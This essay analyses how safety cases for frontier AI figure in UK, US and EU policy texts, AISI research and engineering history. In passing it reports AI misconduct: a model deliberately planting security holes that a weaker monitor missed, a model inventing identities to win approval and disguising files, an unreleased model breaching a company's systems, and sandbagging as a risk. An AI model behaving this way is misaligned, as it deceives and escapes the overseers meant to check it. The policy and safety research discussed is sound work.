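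Under the Code, a company must give this justification even if its model is far from a dangerous tier, so the duty is wider than the one in Google DeepMind's framework.

The company may go ahead only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, so the wording, at least, puts the burden on the developer. If the company can't reach a conclusion, it may not release the model. After release, it must still update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification, such as a serious incident or a gain in capability from new tools. For its most capable models, it must normally send an update every six months even if nothing like this has happened.

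The Code is weaker on models that stay inside the company. A company has to write the report before it places a model on the market, so an internal model may never have one, although the rule about proceeding only at acceptable risk also covers development and internal use. The unreleased OpenAI model that breached Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 shows why that matters. The Code also lets a company treat a model as "similarly safe" to an older one, which lightens some duties, such as outside testing. The older model can qualify because it was on the market before the Code came out, as long as the company knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable, so the comparison may rest on a model that nobody ever had to justify.

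### Who reads it, and can they refuse?

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, gets the report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. A company acting in good faith may send most of the report up to 15 business days late, but it must send its reasons for proceeding in an interim report without delay. This suggests that the drafters thought officials should read those reasons first.

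The public may see much less. Companies publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The summary has to cover the assessment results and the safeguards at a high level, but it does not have to include the justification. An outside scientist could learn that a company had judged its model's cyber risk to be moderate without learning why it considered that level acceptable.

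Samwald and colleagues include no approval step. The AI Office may receive the report on the morning of the release, whereas a nuclear regulator would have had to agree long before. Under the AI Act, the Commission can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but the Act postponed those powers until August 2026, a year after the duties began. The Commission can therefore refuse a model, but usually only after its release. A late refusal is still useful for a chatbot that a company runs on its own servers, but it comes too late to recall copies of a model whose weights anyone can download.

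CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the chapter sets a minimum standard far beyond current industry practice if companies adopt it widely. In a statement on a Future of Life Institute website, the Code's chairs and vice-chairs describe it as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act, and Meta refused to sign it in 2025. A provider that does not sign must still meet Article 55 and show by other means that it does, but it has not promised to justify each model in the terms of Measure 7.2.

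### Reporting a result and arguing from it

The same test leads to different work under the executive order and the EU Code. Suppose a developer gives its model 40 realistic hacking tasks and the model completes 11. The company's framework sets the threshold for dangerous cyber capability at 20.

Under the order, the company would have complied fully by sending the government the score of 11 out of 40 and a description of its safeguards. It would also have complied with a score of 35, because the order required it to report the score but set no limit on it.

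Under the Code, the company has to explain why completing 11 tasks is acceptable, beyond pointing out that 11 is less than 20. Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin that allows for, among other things, evaluators failing to draw out everything the model can do, and the accuracy of similar past assessments. Suppose that users of the company's last model found better ways of prompting it, and within months it could do twice as many of the tasks as it had in testing. If the same happens again, the new model will complete 22 and exceed the threshold. So the company has to add safeguards or show why the doubling won't recur, perhaps because its testers already use the users' prompting methods. It also has to explain why 40 laboratory tasks are a fair stand-in for real attacks, and why 20 was the right threshold.

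The test result includes none of those steps. An official who received only that result would need expertise, time and the history of the previous model to work through them. A duty to report leaves that work to her, whereas a duty to argue makes the company do it first, and she then looks for mistakes.

When a company must argue its case, a fluent justification may hide an awkward result. The Code guards against this in Measure 7.3, which also requires the company to hand over all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If the company argues that the model failed 29 tasks for lack of skill, but two of the five samples show it failing because the test software crashed, the official has grounds to doubt the company's explanation for the other failures.

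### The texts side by side

The table shows whether the terms "safety case" and "assurance case" appear in each text. For the longer texts, the entry covers the part that sets out duties or aims.

| Document | Date | Force | Phrase used? | Closest wording or idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK white paper | March 2023 | Policy, not law | Not in its five principles | Regulators should see that risks are continually managed |
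| White House commitments | July 2023 | Voluntary | No | A duty to make sure products are safe before release |
| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | Binding until January 2025 | Not in its reporting duties | Report red-teaming results and safety measures |
| G7 code of conduct | October 2023 | Voluntary | No | Publish tests of fitness to leave development |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Political | No | "Particularly strong responsibility" |
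| Bletchley chairs' summaries | November 2023 | None | No | Burden of proof stays with vendors |
| Bletchley testing statement | November 2023 | Political | No | Developers devise and conduct safety tests |
| Paper founding AISI | November 2023 | Policy, not law | Not in its three functions | Tests will not declare a system safe |
| UK consultation response | February 2024 | Policy, not law | Not in its conditions for new laws | Binding measures if existing ones prove inadequate |
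| EU AI Act | In force August 2024 | Binding | Not in its duties for systemic-risk models | "Sufficiently substantiated arguments" for an exemption |
| NIST draft on misuse | July 2024 | Voluntary draft | Not in its seven objectives | Manage misuse risk before deployment |
| EU Code, second draft | December 2024 | Draft | Not in Measure 5.3 | "Clear chain of reasoning" from evidence to claims |
| EU Code, final | July 2025 | Voluntary route to compliance with the Act | No | "Detailed justification" that risks are acceptable |

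The texts with the most legal force required the least argument from developers. The executive order could compel companies but required only their results, and the plainest sentence about the burden of proof is in a set of non-binding notes. The EU came closest to combining legal force with a duty to make an argument, by putting the duty in a voluntary code and the power to act on a bad argument in the law behind it.

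## How did the UK AI Safety Institute take up the term?

AISI started as a government testing laboratory, and its first publications were about tests. It published nothing of its own on safety cases for more than six months, and then treated them as a subject for research.

### The first publications

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry to which AISI belongs, published the institute's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, in November 2023, with a foreword by Michelle Donelan. The paper does not use the phrase "safety case". The closest idea is in a box of possible research projects, where DSIT proposed "characterising the claims that can be supported by those evaluations". Anyone writing a safety case has to do this, but DSIT was referring to evaluation methods in general, not to an argument about one model.

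Two publications from February 2024 don't use the phrase either. In *Third progress report*, Hogarth (2024) announced on 5 February that Geoffrey Irving, who had led a Google DeepMind team working on the safety of very advanced AI, was joining AISI as a research director. Irving later became the person most associated with AISI's work on safety cases. On 9 February, the AI Safety Institute (2024) set out its approach to evaluations. It would test models for their usefulness to criminals, their effects on society, their ability to act autonomously and the strength of their safeguards. It described itself as a "secondary check" and took no responsibility for companies' decisions to release models. The primary check was therefore the developer's own, and AISI did not discuss how a developer should explain the result.

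Hogarth also wrote the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), which appeared in the week of the Seoul summit. He listed the interim International Scientific Report, for which AISI provided the secretariat, among the Institute's first products. He didn't mention the interim report's paragraph on safety cases, which was then a few days old. He wrote that many risks come from deploying a model in a particular context and not from the model alone, and he took this as a reason to study how resilient society is. An engineer might instead take it as a reason to write a safety case for each context.

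### "Safety cases at AISI"

AISI's first publication to use the term appears to be *Safety cases at AISI*, a post on the website it launched in May 2024. Irving almost certainly wrote the post, since the October 2024 paper by Buhl and colleagues cites "Irving, 2024" as evidence that governments were interested in safety cases. The post must therefore have been published between late May and October.

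AISI tied its definition of a safety case to "a particular training or deployment context". The definition includes the context that the interim report had left out, and it covers training as well as deployment.

The models of 2024 were not capable enough to escape human control irreversibly, so AISI thought capability tests were sufficient to rule that risk out. Much more capable models might need different arguments and evidence, which AISI wanted to work out before anyone built such models. It also liked the flexibility of safety cases, because developers were taking different approaches to safety and each could base its argument on its own approach.

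AISI planned to become a hub for this research. It would write its own sketches of safety cases, advise companies and other researchers on theirs, and look for flaws in the results. It had already started working with two unnamed frontier developers and with Apollo Research, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might work against their developers.

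The Institute acknowledged that nobody could yet write a full safety case for models significantly more advanced than those of the time. A sketch would describe how one safety method might work and what evidence would support it, with guesses where the evidence did not exist. For example, a developer might argue that it can contain a model because a red team tried to break the containment and failed. The writer would have to specify where the model runs, what contains it, and whether the red team may keep trying after a failure. The Institute preferred guesses that specific to a vaguer argument because other people can find the mistakes in them.

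One of the three main obstacles to safety cases that AISI expected was that every method for making very capable AI safe depended on open scientific questions, so a safety case written in 2024 would have to assume the results of future experiments. Another was that much of the evidence would be negative, such as a red team's failure to find a flaw, and the strength of such evidence depends on how good the search was. For example, if there is an even chance that a safety method has a serious flaw, and a red team that would find the flaw nine times out of ten finds nothing, the chance that it exists falls to about 9%. If the team would have found it only one time in five, the chance is still about 44%. The developer therefore needs a separate argument that its red team was skilled and had good reason to try hard.

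Researchers also disagreed widely about the risks and the remedies. One dispute was whether people could use AI models to help supervise more capable ones. AISI had published discouraging evidence in February. In an experiment by Redwood Research, a weaker model checked code in which a more capable model had deliberately left security holes, and it missed them about half the time. AISI saw such disagreements as a reason to start sketching safety cases early, since a written argument gives the two sides something specific to dispute.

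### What safety cases add to testing

On 24 October 2024 AISI published *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a long account of its testing. The report doesn't use the phrase "safety case", but it contains many of the materials for one. AISI was mapping the steps by which a capability could lead to harm, which it calls risk modelling. It was also working on capability thresholds and wanted to decide in advance which test results would count as crossing them. It acknowledged that a test often stands in for something too dangerous to try, so somebody has to show that the test is a good substitute.

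AISI still doubted that outside testers could certify a system as safe, but it thought they could check companies' claims about their models. This fits well with safety cases, in which the developer would make the argument and AISI or another tester would check the parts that depend on capabilities.

AISI did not propose that arrangement as a procedure. In November, on its first anniversary, it reported that it had evaluated 16 models. It mentioned safety cases once, as one of the subjects on which it was seeking outside collaborators.

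### What AISI asked of companies before San Francisco

AISI's main dealings with companies about their safety policies that autumn involved a conference on frontier AI safety frameworks. It announced the event on 19 September 2024, according to a freedom of information response by DSIT (2024), and held it with GovAI in the San Francisco Bay Area on 21 and 22 November. Attendance was by invitation only and limited to about 100 people.

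The call for submissions, in the AI Security Institute's *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks* (2024), follows the numbered paragraphs of the Seoul commitments. AISI invited companies to present their frameworks, finished or in draft, and asked everyone about model evaluations, thresholds, safeguards, the protection of model weights, internal governance and outside scrutiny. Some of the questions would be useful to a safety case writer:

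- How should evaluation results feed into a risk assessment, and what else should count?
- How can anyone validate a threshold, and who should set it?
- How can anyone assess whether safeguards are adequate and robust?
- What can developers adapt from good practice in other industries?

The last of these was the obvious place to mention safety cases, but AISI did not. It also left out how a company should show that a particular model's residual risk is below its threshold, the question that the Seoul commitments had made most pressing. At about the same time, GovAI's own researchers were recommending that governments encourage companies to write and share safety cases. The UK government's press release on the conference listed developers' safety plans, evaluations, transparency and ways of setting thresholds as the subjects for discussion.

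Sending something in was voluntary, and AISI intended to publish most of the submissions.

### A template for one argument

In the same month, three GovAI researchers and four from AISI, including Irving, published *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), a worked example of part of a safety case. The paper shows how a developer could argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous in cyberattacks. It correctly describes safety cases as "consistent with" the Seoul commitments.

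The top claim in the paper's diagram is that the whole system poses no unacceptable risk if deployed. The paper leaves that claim as a placeholder and argues for one part of it, that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The steps of that argument are set out below it in the diagram.

1. Cyberattacks are either conventional or novel. A developer can list conventional attacks and test for them. It can't test for attacks that nobody has thought of, so it needs evidence that it will monitor for them after release, revise the safety case if one appears, and take the model offline quickly in an emergency.
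2. The developer divides conventional attacks into risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, the model lets someone without technical expertise find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The developer must examine at least the "easiest" risk models, on the reasoning that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.
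3. For each risk model, the developer picks tasks that stand in for the real attack. Goemans and colleagues use "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. One set tests the discovery of weaknesses and another their exploitation.
4. The developer shows that the model scores below a set threshold on these tasks, whether it works alone, with some human help, or as an assistant to a person.
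5. Finally, the developer shows that the testers brought out everything the model could do. They should have tried many prompts, given it tools and trained it further on similar tasks. They should also have checked for sandbagging, which means that a model performs badly on purpose.

Each step needs its own evidence. The evidence for the risk models could be published research and outside review, and the evidence for the tasks could be experiments that show how novices and apprentices score without AI. The test results support only the fourth step. The developer would also hand over transcripts of the test runs for independent review.

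Suppose there are 30 challenges, and novices with an internet connection solve four on average while apprentices solve twelve. Novices who use the model solve seven. Under the template, the model "cannot uplift" novices because they still solve fewer challenges than apprentices, even though they solve 75% more than they did without it. The developer would have to explain why that improvement is acceptable. The improvement matters more if thousands of novices use the model, and Goemans and colleagues concede that they need a better way to account for larger or more frequent attacks.

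They also record "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence. For example, testers may choose tasks at which the model does badly because their employer wants to release it. Governments keep some methods of attack secret, so a company's list of risk models may have gaps. A hostile state may have better training data than the testers and so get more out of the model. The developer can address some of these defeaters by setting low thresholds, but a full safety case would have to address them all.

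The weakest step is probably the appeal to the easiest risk models, which assumes that tasks easy for people are also easy for AI. AISI's October account gives some reason to doubt this, since the Institute had found that a model's performance could vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity. A model might fail an apprentice's first exercise and still be good at something that takes a person years to learn.

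In a post about its *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) said that evaluators already make an inability argument implicitly whenever they use capability tests to show that a system is safe. The template spells out that argument so people can see where they disagree and where it will stop working. AISI called the template a proof of concept and noted that a full case would also cover things like a company's safety culture and staff training. It set no thresholds, since governments had agreed in Seoul to work on those together. It invited organisations to try the template on real systems and to get in touch.

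The inability argument has weakened quickly, as AISI expected. The Institute had warned that confidence in it should fall as test scores approached the thresholds, and that developers would then have to argue from their safeguards. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reports that by April 2026 AISI had documented models completing cybersecurity tasks at the level of professionals with more than ten years of experience. It would be very hard to argue that such a model can't help a novice reach apprentice level. Around the start of July 2026, the AI Security Institute also reported that testers measure greater capability when they let an AI agent use more computing power, so a low score may partly reflect how much computing power the tester allowed.

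Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that the models of 2024 could deliberately underperform, or sandbag. In August 2026, Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* reported a test in which Anthropic's Mythos invented identities to get its actions approved and rewrote files to look harmless. After that, a developer could no longer dismiss the possibility of sandbagging in a single sentence, although what Mythos did was not itself sandbagging.

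### A policy for the company, an argument for the system

In February 2025 AISI published a paper on how companies could use safety cases. An accompanying post by Buhl, Hilton, Masterson and Irving describes a safety case as a test of one system against its developer's framework.

AISI's scheme supplies much of what the Seoul commitments lacked. The companies had promised to assess residual risk before going ahead with a model that reached a threshold, but not to write the assessment down. Under AISI's scheme, the assessment is a document with a claim, evidence and an argument connecting them. In the process Buhl and colleagues describe, the writer sends this safety case to a red team, which either approves it or rejects it with comments. An approved case goes to a decision-maker, who can also reject it. The Seoul commitments don't provide for either rejection.

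A safety case is also useful after a model is released. In one example, somebody posts a jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards) on social media, and the company's response team checks whether the safety case accounted for it. If it did, the existing safeguards may be enough.

Safety cases also benefit the frameworks themselves. A company can't list today the exact safeguards it will need for a model nobody understands yet. In their October 2024 paper, Buhl and colleagues suggest that a framework could instead require safeguards sufficient to prevent unacceptable risk, with a safety case to show that they are. That seems sensible, but the flexibility is only safe if the company makes the safety case. A company that adopts the flexible wording and skips the safety case has promised less than one with a fixed list.

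AISI's researchers thought that safety cases were currently most useful for decisions inside companies, and that developers might later share them with third parties or publish them. The scheme therefore adds the missing safety argument and an internal reviewer to the Seoul commitments, but leaves outside review optional.

### What AISI could not yet do

The 2025 post is blunt that "we can't yet write full and correct safety cases", because nobody knows how to argue robustly that a frontier system is safe. Buhl and colleagues list four open problems of method:

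- how to state the claim at the top
- which notation suits frontier AI best
- how to put a number on confidence in an argument
- how far arguments and test results apply beyond the case at hand

Papers with overlapping authors had already differed on whether the top claim of a safety case should include a number. In October 2024 the GovAI team illustrated the claim with a numerical limit on the yearly chance of a mass-casualty event. A month later Goemans and colleagues chose not to use a number, because nobody could evaluate one reliably and it would suggest more rigour than the evidence allowed. A developer can't show that it meets a numerical limit, but a phrase like "no unacceptable risk" leaves plenty of room for a generous interpretation.

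The third problem matters because the template treats each claim as either true or false. If an argument depends on ten independent claims all being true, and the developer is 95% sure of each, the developer should be only about 60% sure of the conclusion (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). A reader who finds each claim convincing on its own could easily miss this.

There are also technical problems, such as whether testers are bringing out a model's full abilities and whether future models might sandbag. AISI hoped to make progress on many of the problems by writing more sketches and templates. That is reasonable for the questions of method, but better notation won't solve the technical problems, which need experiments.

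### From research to requirement?

AISI's own list of its work on the subject, *Safety Cases*, had five entries in December 2025:

| Date | Title |
|---|---|
| 12 December 2024 | Safety case template for frontier AI: A cyber inability argument |
| 28 January 2025 | A sketch of an AI control safety case |
| 10 February 2025 | Safety Cases: A scalable approach to Frontier AI safety |
| 6 May 2025 | An alignment safety case sketch based on debate |
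| 5 June 2025 | An example safety case for safeguards against misuse |

The sketch based on debate draws on the method Irving was known for before he joined AISI, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge their answers. The newest entry was already six months old. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, none of the work it cites on safety cases for alignment, including AISI's, had been through formal peer review, probably because the field moves so fast.

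Nothing on the list is binding. Although AISI is part of a ministry, its papers record what its researchers and their collaborators think a good argument would look like, rather than what the government wants. DSIT wrote at the start that the Institute "will not determine government regulation". Ministers would have to make any government policy on safety cases, and through late 2026 they had announced none.

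By November 2024 the government was planning to define AISI's role in law. The proposed Frontier AI Bill would have made evaluations mandatory, but it had not passed by early 2026, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. If a company refused to let AISI test a model before release, nobody had a duty to tell Parliament or the public. In August 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would consider regulation to force testing before deployment if it proved necessary, according to ITPro's *Reports*.

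AISI depended on developers' goodwill for access to their models, as that autumn showed. In September, according to AISI, Anthropic was not letting any organisation outside the US use its Mythos 5.1 model. By 12 October, AISI was again testing the newest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but still under voluntary agreements, The Indian Express reports in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Without access to a model, AISI could in principle read its safety case but would struggle to check it.

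Narayan announced new measures in a speech on the same day. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* lists planned amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on reporting serious incidents and near misses, reducing AI risks to essential services, and reviewing serious incidents properly. Most of these duties begin after an incident or near miss, whereas a developer would write a safety case beforehand.

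His message to developers came closer. He told them, "If you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system," according to Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026). He left each company to judge whether its control was adequate and did not ask for its reasons.

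## Why did the UK paper and the Seoul commitments not name safety cases, and does it matter?

Nobody who drafted the October 2023 paper or the Seoul commitments appears to have explained publicly why the term is missing. Buhl and colleagues described for AISI in 2025 how safety cases could support companies' frameworks, but didn't say why the companies had not promised any. Nobody may have proposed the term. Any explanation therefore has to rest on dates, wording and what the UK government was doing elsewhere. This evidence can make some reasons unlikely, but it can't show what the drafters were thinking.

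### Too early?

Timing explains fairly well why the October 2023 paper did not name safety cases. It came out before AISI existed and five months before Clymer and colleagues published their detailed proposal for AI safety cases in March 2024.

Timing explains the omission from the Seoul commitments less well. By 21 May 2024 the proposal was two months old. The interim report had been out for four days, and AISI had hosted its secretariat, so someone in the UK government had presumably read its paragraph on safety cases (page 71). But the companies had to agree to the commitments, so the wording was probably close to final by then, and one paragraph in a scientific review would have been a weak reason to reopen it.

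In November 2024, AISI's call for papers on company frameworks did not use the term "safety case". Unfamiliarity can't explain the omission, because AISI's staff were then finishing a safety case template with GovAI. The call followed the numbered paragraphs of the Seoul commitments, so it may have repeated their omission without anybody deciding to leave the term out.

### Nobody to send it to?

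Both texts were voluntary, and the UK had no regulator for frontier AI that could have received a safety case. The government still asked for something similar in the October paper. It wanted developers to justify training runs to "relevant government authorities", which it acknowledged might still be under development.

Companies can write safety cases for their own decisions without a regulator. Buhl and colleagues also suggest that developers could submit them to a government that has no power to penalise or block anyone, extending reporting duties that already existed in the US. Officials would gain practice in reading safety cases and could ask for stronger powers later if the evidence justified them. So the lack of a regulator explains why neither text made safety cases compulsory, but not why neither suggested them.

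### Beyond the science?

AISI's researchers conceded in 2025 that nobody could yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system. The government had similar doubts around the Bletchley summit, when it ruled out using AISI's tests to declare a system safe. That position is probably the closest thing to a statement of the drafters' views, although it concerns the government's tests rather than what companies should write.

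If the drafters did share those doubts, they had a good reason not to ask for a document that concludes a system is "safe enough". But they included other measures in the October paper while conceding that some might prove infeasible, so doubt alone was not enough to exclude a measure.

The doubts mattered less for the models of the time, since companies could still make an inability argument, which holds that a model isn't capable of causing serious harm. For more dangerous models, Buhl and colleagues respond that if nobody can make an adequate case, the company shouldn't deploy the model. A company might well hesitate to commit to that.

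### Too many signatures?

The need for agreement best explains why the Seoul commitments don't name safety cases. The 16 original signatories had their headquarters in six countries, and phrases such as "as appropriate" and "if at all" look like the result of negotiation. The commitments also omit the British rule of "as low as reasonably practicable", which was in the UK paper of October 2023. The UK government needed nobody else's signature for that paper.

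"Safety case" is also a largely British term, and it had a mixed reputation in the US, where nine of the signatories were based. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* describes a mostly American debate after the Deepwater Horizon disaster over whether offshore oil regulators should use safety cases. Some signatories would have disliked the substance of safety cases too. Meta later refused to sign the EU Code, which asks for a written justification for each model, though it may have had other objections.

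At least one signatory could probably have accepted the term "safety case", since Google DeepMind later adopted it for its own framework. Google's sister company Waymo had also published its approach to safety cases for self-driving cars in 2023. But sixteen companies usually agree only on what the least willing of them will accept, so one willing company wouldn't have been enough.

None of this applies to the October paper, which nobody had to sign. For that text, the dates are still the best explanation.

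### Where the British state already asked for safety cases

The UK government almost certainly knew about safety cases, because other parts of it already used them for software and one was extending them to cover AI.

The clearest example is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, a directive whose published version dates from November 2024. It covers every defence project that includes AI. If the AI brings its own safety risks, project teams must analyse them and include them "in the relevant wider safety cases". They must do the same for security risks, such as tampering with the training data. The directive uses "must" for compulsory actions.

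The ministry knew that this would be difficult. In ordinary software, engineers can trace each requirement to the code that meets it, and back again. With machine learning they often can't, because the detailed behaviour comes from the training data instead of written code. The ministry therefore sees a need for recorded arguments about why a major or high-risk system should use AI instead of something else. It also lets a team argue that an AI system is no riskier than the person or technology it replaces. It concedes that in some applications the difficulty of assurance will present too much risk, and that teams must not adopt AI there.

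The same rules apply to suppliers. The supplier of a machine learning model that will affect safety must have evidence to support confidence in the safety argument. If it has built on somebody else's software, it must also argue convincingly that this hasn't undermined confidence in the result. A defence contractor that built on a frontier model would therefore have to make that argument about a model whose developer had promised at Seoul only to publish a framework.

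Work on the directive overlapped with the summit. Three days after the companies made their commitments, the Army and the Submarine Delivery Agency were already briefing the Ministry of Defence's outside advisers on how they were putting the policy into practice, according to *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024). The clause on safety cases probably wasn't a later addition, because the ministry has long required safety cases for its equipment.

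Health software is an older example. The National Health Service (NHS) in England has had two clinical safety standards since 2009, one for manufacturers of health IT systems (DCB0129) and one for the organisations that use them. The NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* explains that a manufacturer has to give the hospital a Clinical Safety Case Report, which sets out the risks it has identified and the controls it has built in. Under ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, the manufacturer may keep most of its documents private.

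A company that sells hospitals a tool for summarising consultations therefore has to write a safety case for the tool, but the developer of the general-purpose model it uses doesn't have to write one for the model. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, the standards don't adequately address the risks of AI, and health bodies need only "have regard to" them. Parliament has since created powers to make future versions binding on those bodies and on IT suppliers.

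The law on self-driving vehicles is weaker evidence. The Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul commitments, and lets the government decide which vehicles may drive themselves. Its standard is that they should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. According to Buhl and colleagues, companies commonly defend a similar claim in safety cases for such vehicles. But Parliament left later regulations to set the details of what a company must submit, so the Act by itself doesn't show that ministers wanted safety cases.

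### What the contrast rules out

The examples from defence and health make novelty and scientific uncertainty look like weaker explanations. British officials had decades of experience with safety cases, even if nobody had yet adapted them to frontier models. The Ministry of Defence asked for safety cases despite scientific uncertainty, and told its teams to do without AI where the argument would be too weak.

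However, the Ministry of Defence and the hospitals are customers who know what the system is for and can decline to buy it. In defence, the safety case also has designated readers, since Ministry of Defence guidance describes it as the way to submit safety information to internal regulators and the authorities that issue approvals. The ministry that wrote the October paper was not buying the models and could not refuse them.

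The defence teams also had an easier task, because they were adding AI to the safety case of a larger system, such as a submarine, and engineers already knew how to write safety cases for those systems. A frontier developer would have had to write one from scratch, for a product with no single use. Even a small AI addition to an existing safety case can be awkward, though. The Military Aviation Authority's *MAA RN 2025 04* (2025) warns that AI may bring risks that are difficult to quantify in an aircraft's overall safety case.

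Most plausibly, the October drafters had no detailed proposal to draw on, and the Seoul drafters needed wording that 16 companies would sign. In both cases the government could not insist on safety cases as a customer could. This is an inference, and a single published email from a drafter could disprove it.

### Why the omission might matter

People who think the omission matters worry that a company could set a threshold and then assert, without giving an argument, that its model falls below it. Reviewers would then have no reasoning to check.

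Buhl and colleagues point out that a written argument also makes it easier to see what happens to the claim when the evidence changes. Suppose a company decides that at most 200 dangerous requests a month may get past its chatbot's filter. Users make 10,000 such requests a month, and in tests the filter stops 99% of them, so about 100 get through. Later, outside researchers find that it stops only 97%, so about 300 get through. If the company has written out its argument, anyone who reads it can see that the claim depended on the filter and has now failed. If the company has published only a statement that its model is within the limit, the researchers may not know that their finding matters.

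This is a good argument for requiring written reasons, but a weaker one for using the term "safety case". The EU Code achieved most of what the argument calls for without the term. A public threshold may also be easier for outsiders to check. Buhl and colleagues concede that safety cases may be long, technical and partly secret, so that outsiders struggle to tell whether anyone reviewed them properly.

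### Nimrod

On the other hand, a demand for safety cases in 2023 or 2024 might have produced documents without making anything safer. The best evidence for this comes from the British military, which had required safety cases for years.

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft designed in the 1960s, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in flight. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) recounts that BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

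Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the review, described the failure again in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). The manufacturer took four years over the safety case and charged several hundred thousand pounds. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base had no part in it, and few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation, with 40% of the risks, including the one that destroyed the aircraft, still not properly dealt with.

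The people involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The phrase comes from the review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Haddon-Cave thought the problem went well beyond one aircraft. Military safety cases were too long, partly so that consultants could justify their invoices, and they gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors tended to check the process instead of the substance. He called the result "paper safety".

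Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints in his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. One former railway inspector told him that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was any good.

Much of this could easily have happened with AI. In 2023 a company could have reasoned that its chatbot had been on the market for months without a disaster and so was "safe anyway". Several leading models were already public, so their developers would have written safety cases after release, when a bad conclusion would have meant withdrawing a popular product. A company in a hurry could also have hired consultants to write its safety case.

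### Leveson and confirmation bias

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson made a more general criticism. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) defines a safety case narrowly, as an argument for why a system is safe. People who set out to write such an argument tend to look for evidence in its favour and overlook the rest, a tendency known as confirmation bias. According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025), she also objects to safety cases written after the system is finished, when it is too late to change the design, and to those treated as paperwork.

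Even supporters of safety cases take the risk of confirmation bias seriously. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call it credible, though they reject some other objections as resting on false premises, such as the belief that engineers only write safety cases at the end of development. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, goes further and reports research suggesting that writing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible.

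The bias would be hard to control in a frontier AI company. Its staff choose the tests, the thresholds and when to stop looking for problems, and they may own shares that rise in value if the model comes out on time.

### The replies

Haddon-Cave himself called safety cases "invaluable" and recommended that the ministry keep them, provided that it wrote them in-house, made them shorter and involved the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. His review found that a careful safety case would have saved the Nimrod. The loss is therefore evidence against writing safety cases badly, although it also shows that a large organisation with long experience can do so for years without noticing.

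Wilkinson argues that regulators can counter confirmation bias by challenging the safety case rigorously, as they do in the British and Australian offshore industries. He regulated North Sea oil for the UK's Health and Safety Executive in the 1990s and helped develop its safety case regime, so he isn't neutral, but he knows how the challenge works in practice. He also disputes Leveson's statement that industries using safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. He says that she gives no source and that the published North Sea data don't support her statement. Those data begin only in the late 1990s, several years after the regime started, so they can't show whether safety cases improved safety either. Major accidents are too rare, and have too many causes, for anyone to settle the question easily.

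Wilkinson's reply supports the sceptics' position on 2023, because the UK had no AI regulator able to mount that challenge. Buhl and colleagues, who favour safety cases, agree that a capable review body is essential. They say that using safety cases may be inadvisable if nobody deals with the open problems of method and review.

Independent review is not enough either, because the flawed Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser. Reviewers also need time, access and a reason to look for faults. Clymer and colleagues' risk case, in which outsiders argue that the system is dangerous, would give them that reason.

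In Hawkins's method, the writers pause after each level of the argument and look for reasons it might be wrong before going on to the next. He separates evidence against a claim from evidence against the reasoning behind it. If a company claims that its chatbot gives criminals no useful help with invoice fraud, a log of a successful fraud would contradict the claim. If the testers' scoring program turned out to have missed half the successes, the claim might still be true but would lack support. Independent reviewers then read the safety case, perhaps several times during development, and the writers update it when the system changes.

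This is a sensible procedure, and a company could use it without waiting for a regulator. Hawkins illustrates it with a simplified insulin pump that has three hazards. A frontier model has far more, including some that nobody has thought of. The method also relies on people to look hard for faults in their own work, which the staff in the Nimrod case failed to do.

### Would naming them have helped?

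Experience in the NHS suggests that naming safety cases achieves little by itself. After more than 15 years of clinical safety standards and thousands of trained safety officers, NHS England's focus groups still found the mechanisms for securing compliance insufficient. They supported keeping the standards mandatory because they thought voluntary compliance would not be enough. The Seoul commitments were voluntary, so adding "safety case" to them would probably have produced a few careful safety cases from companies already inclined to write them and some thin ones from the rest.

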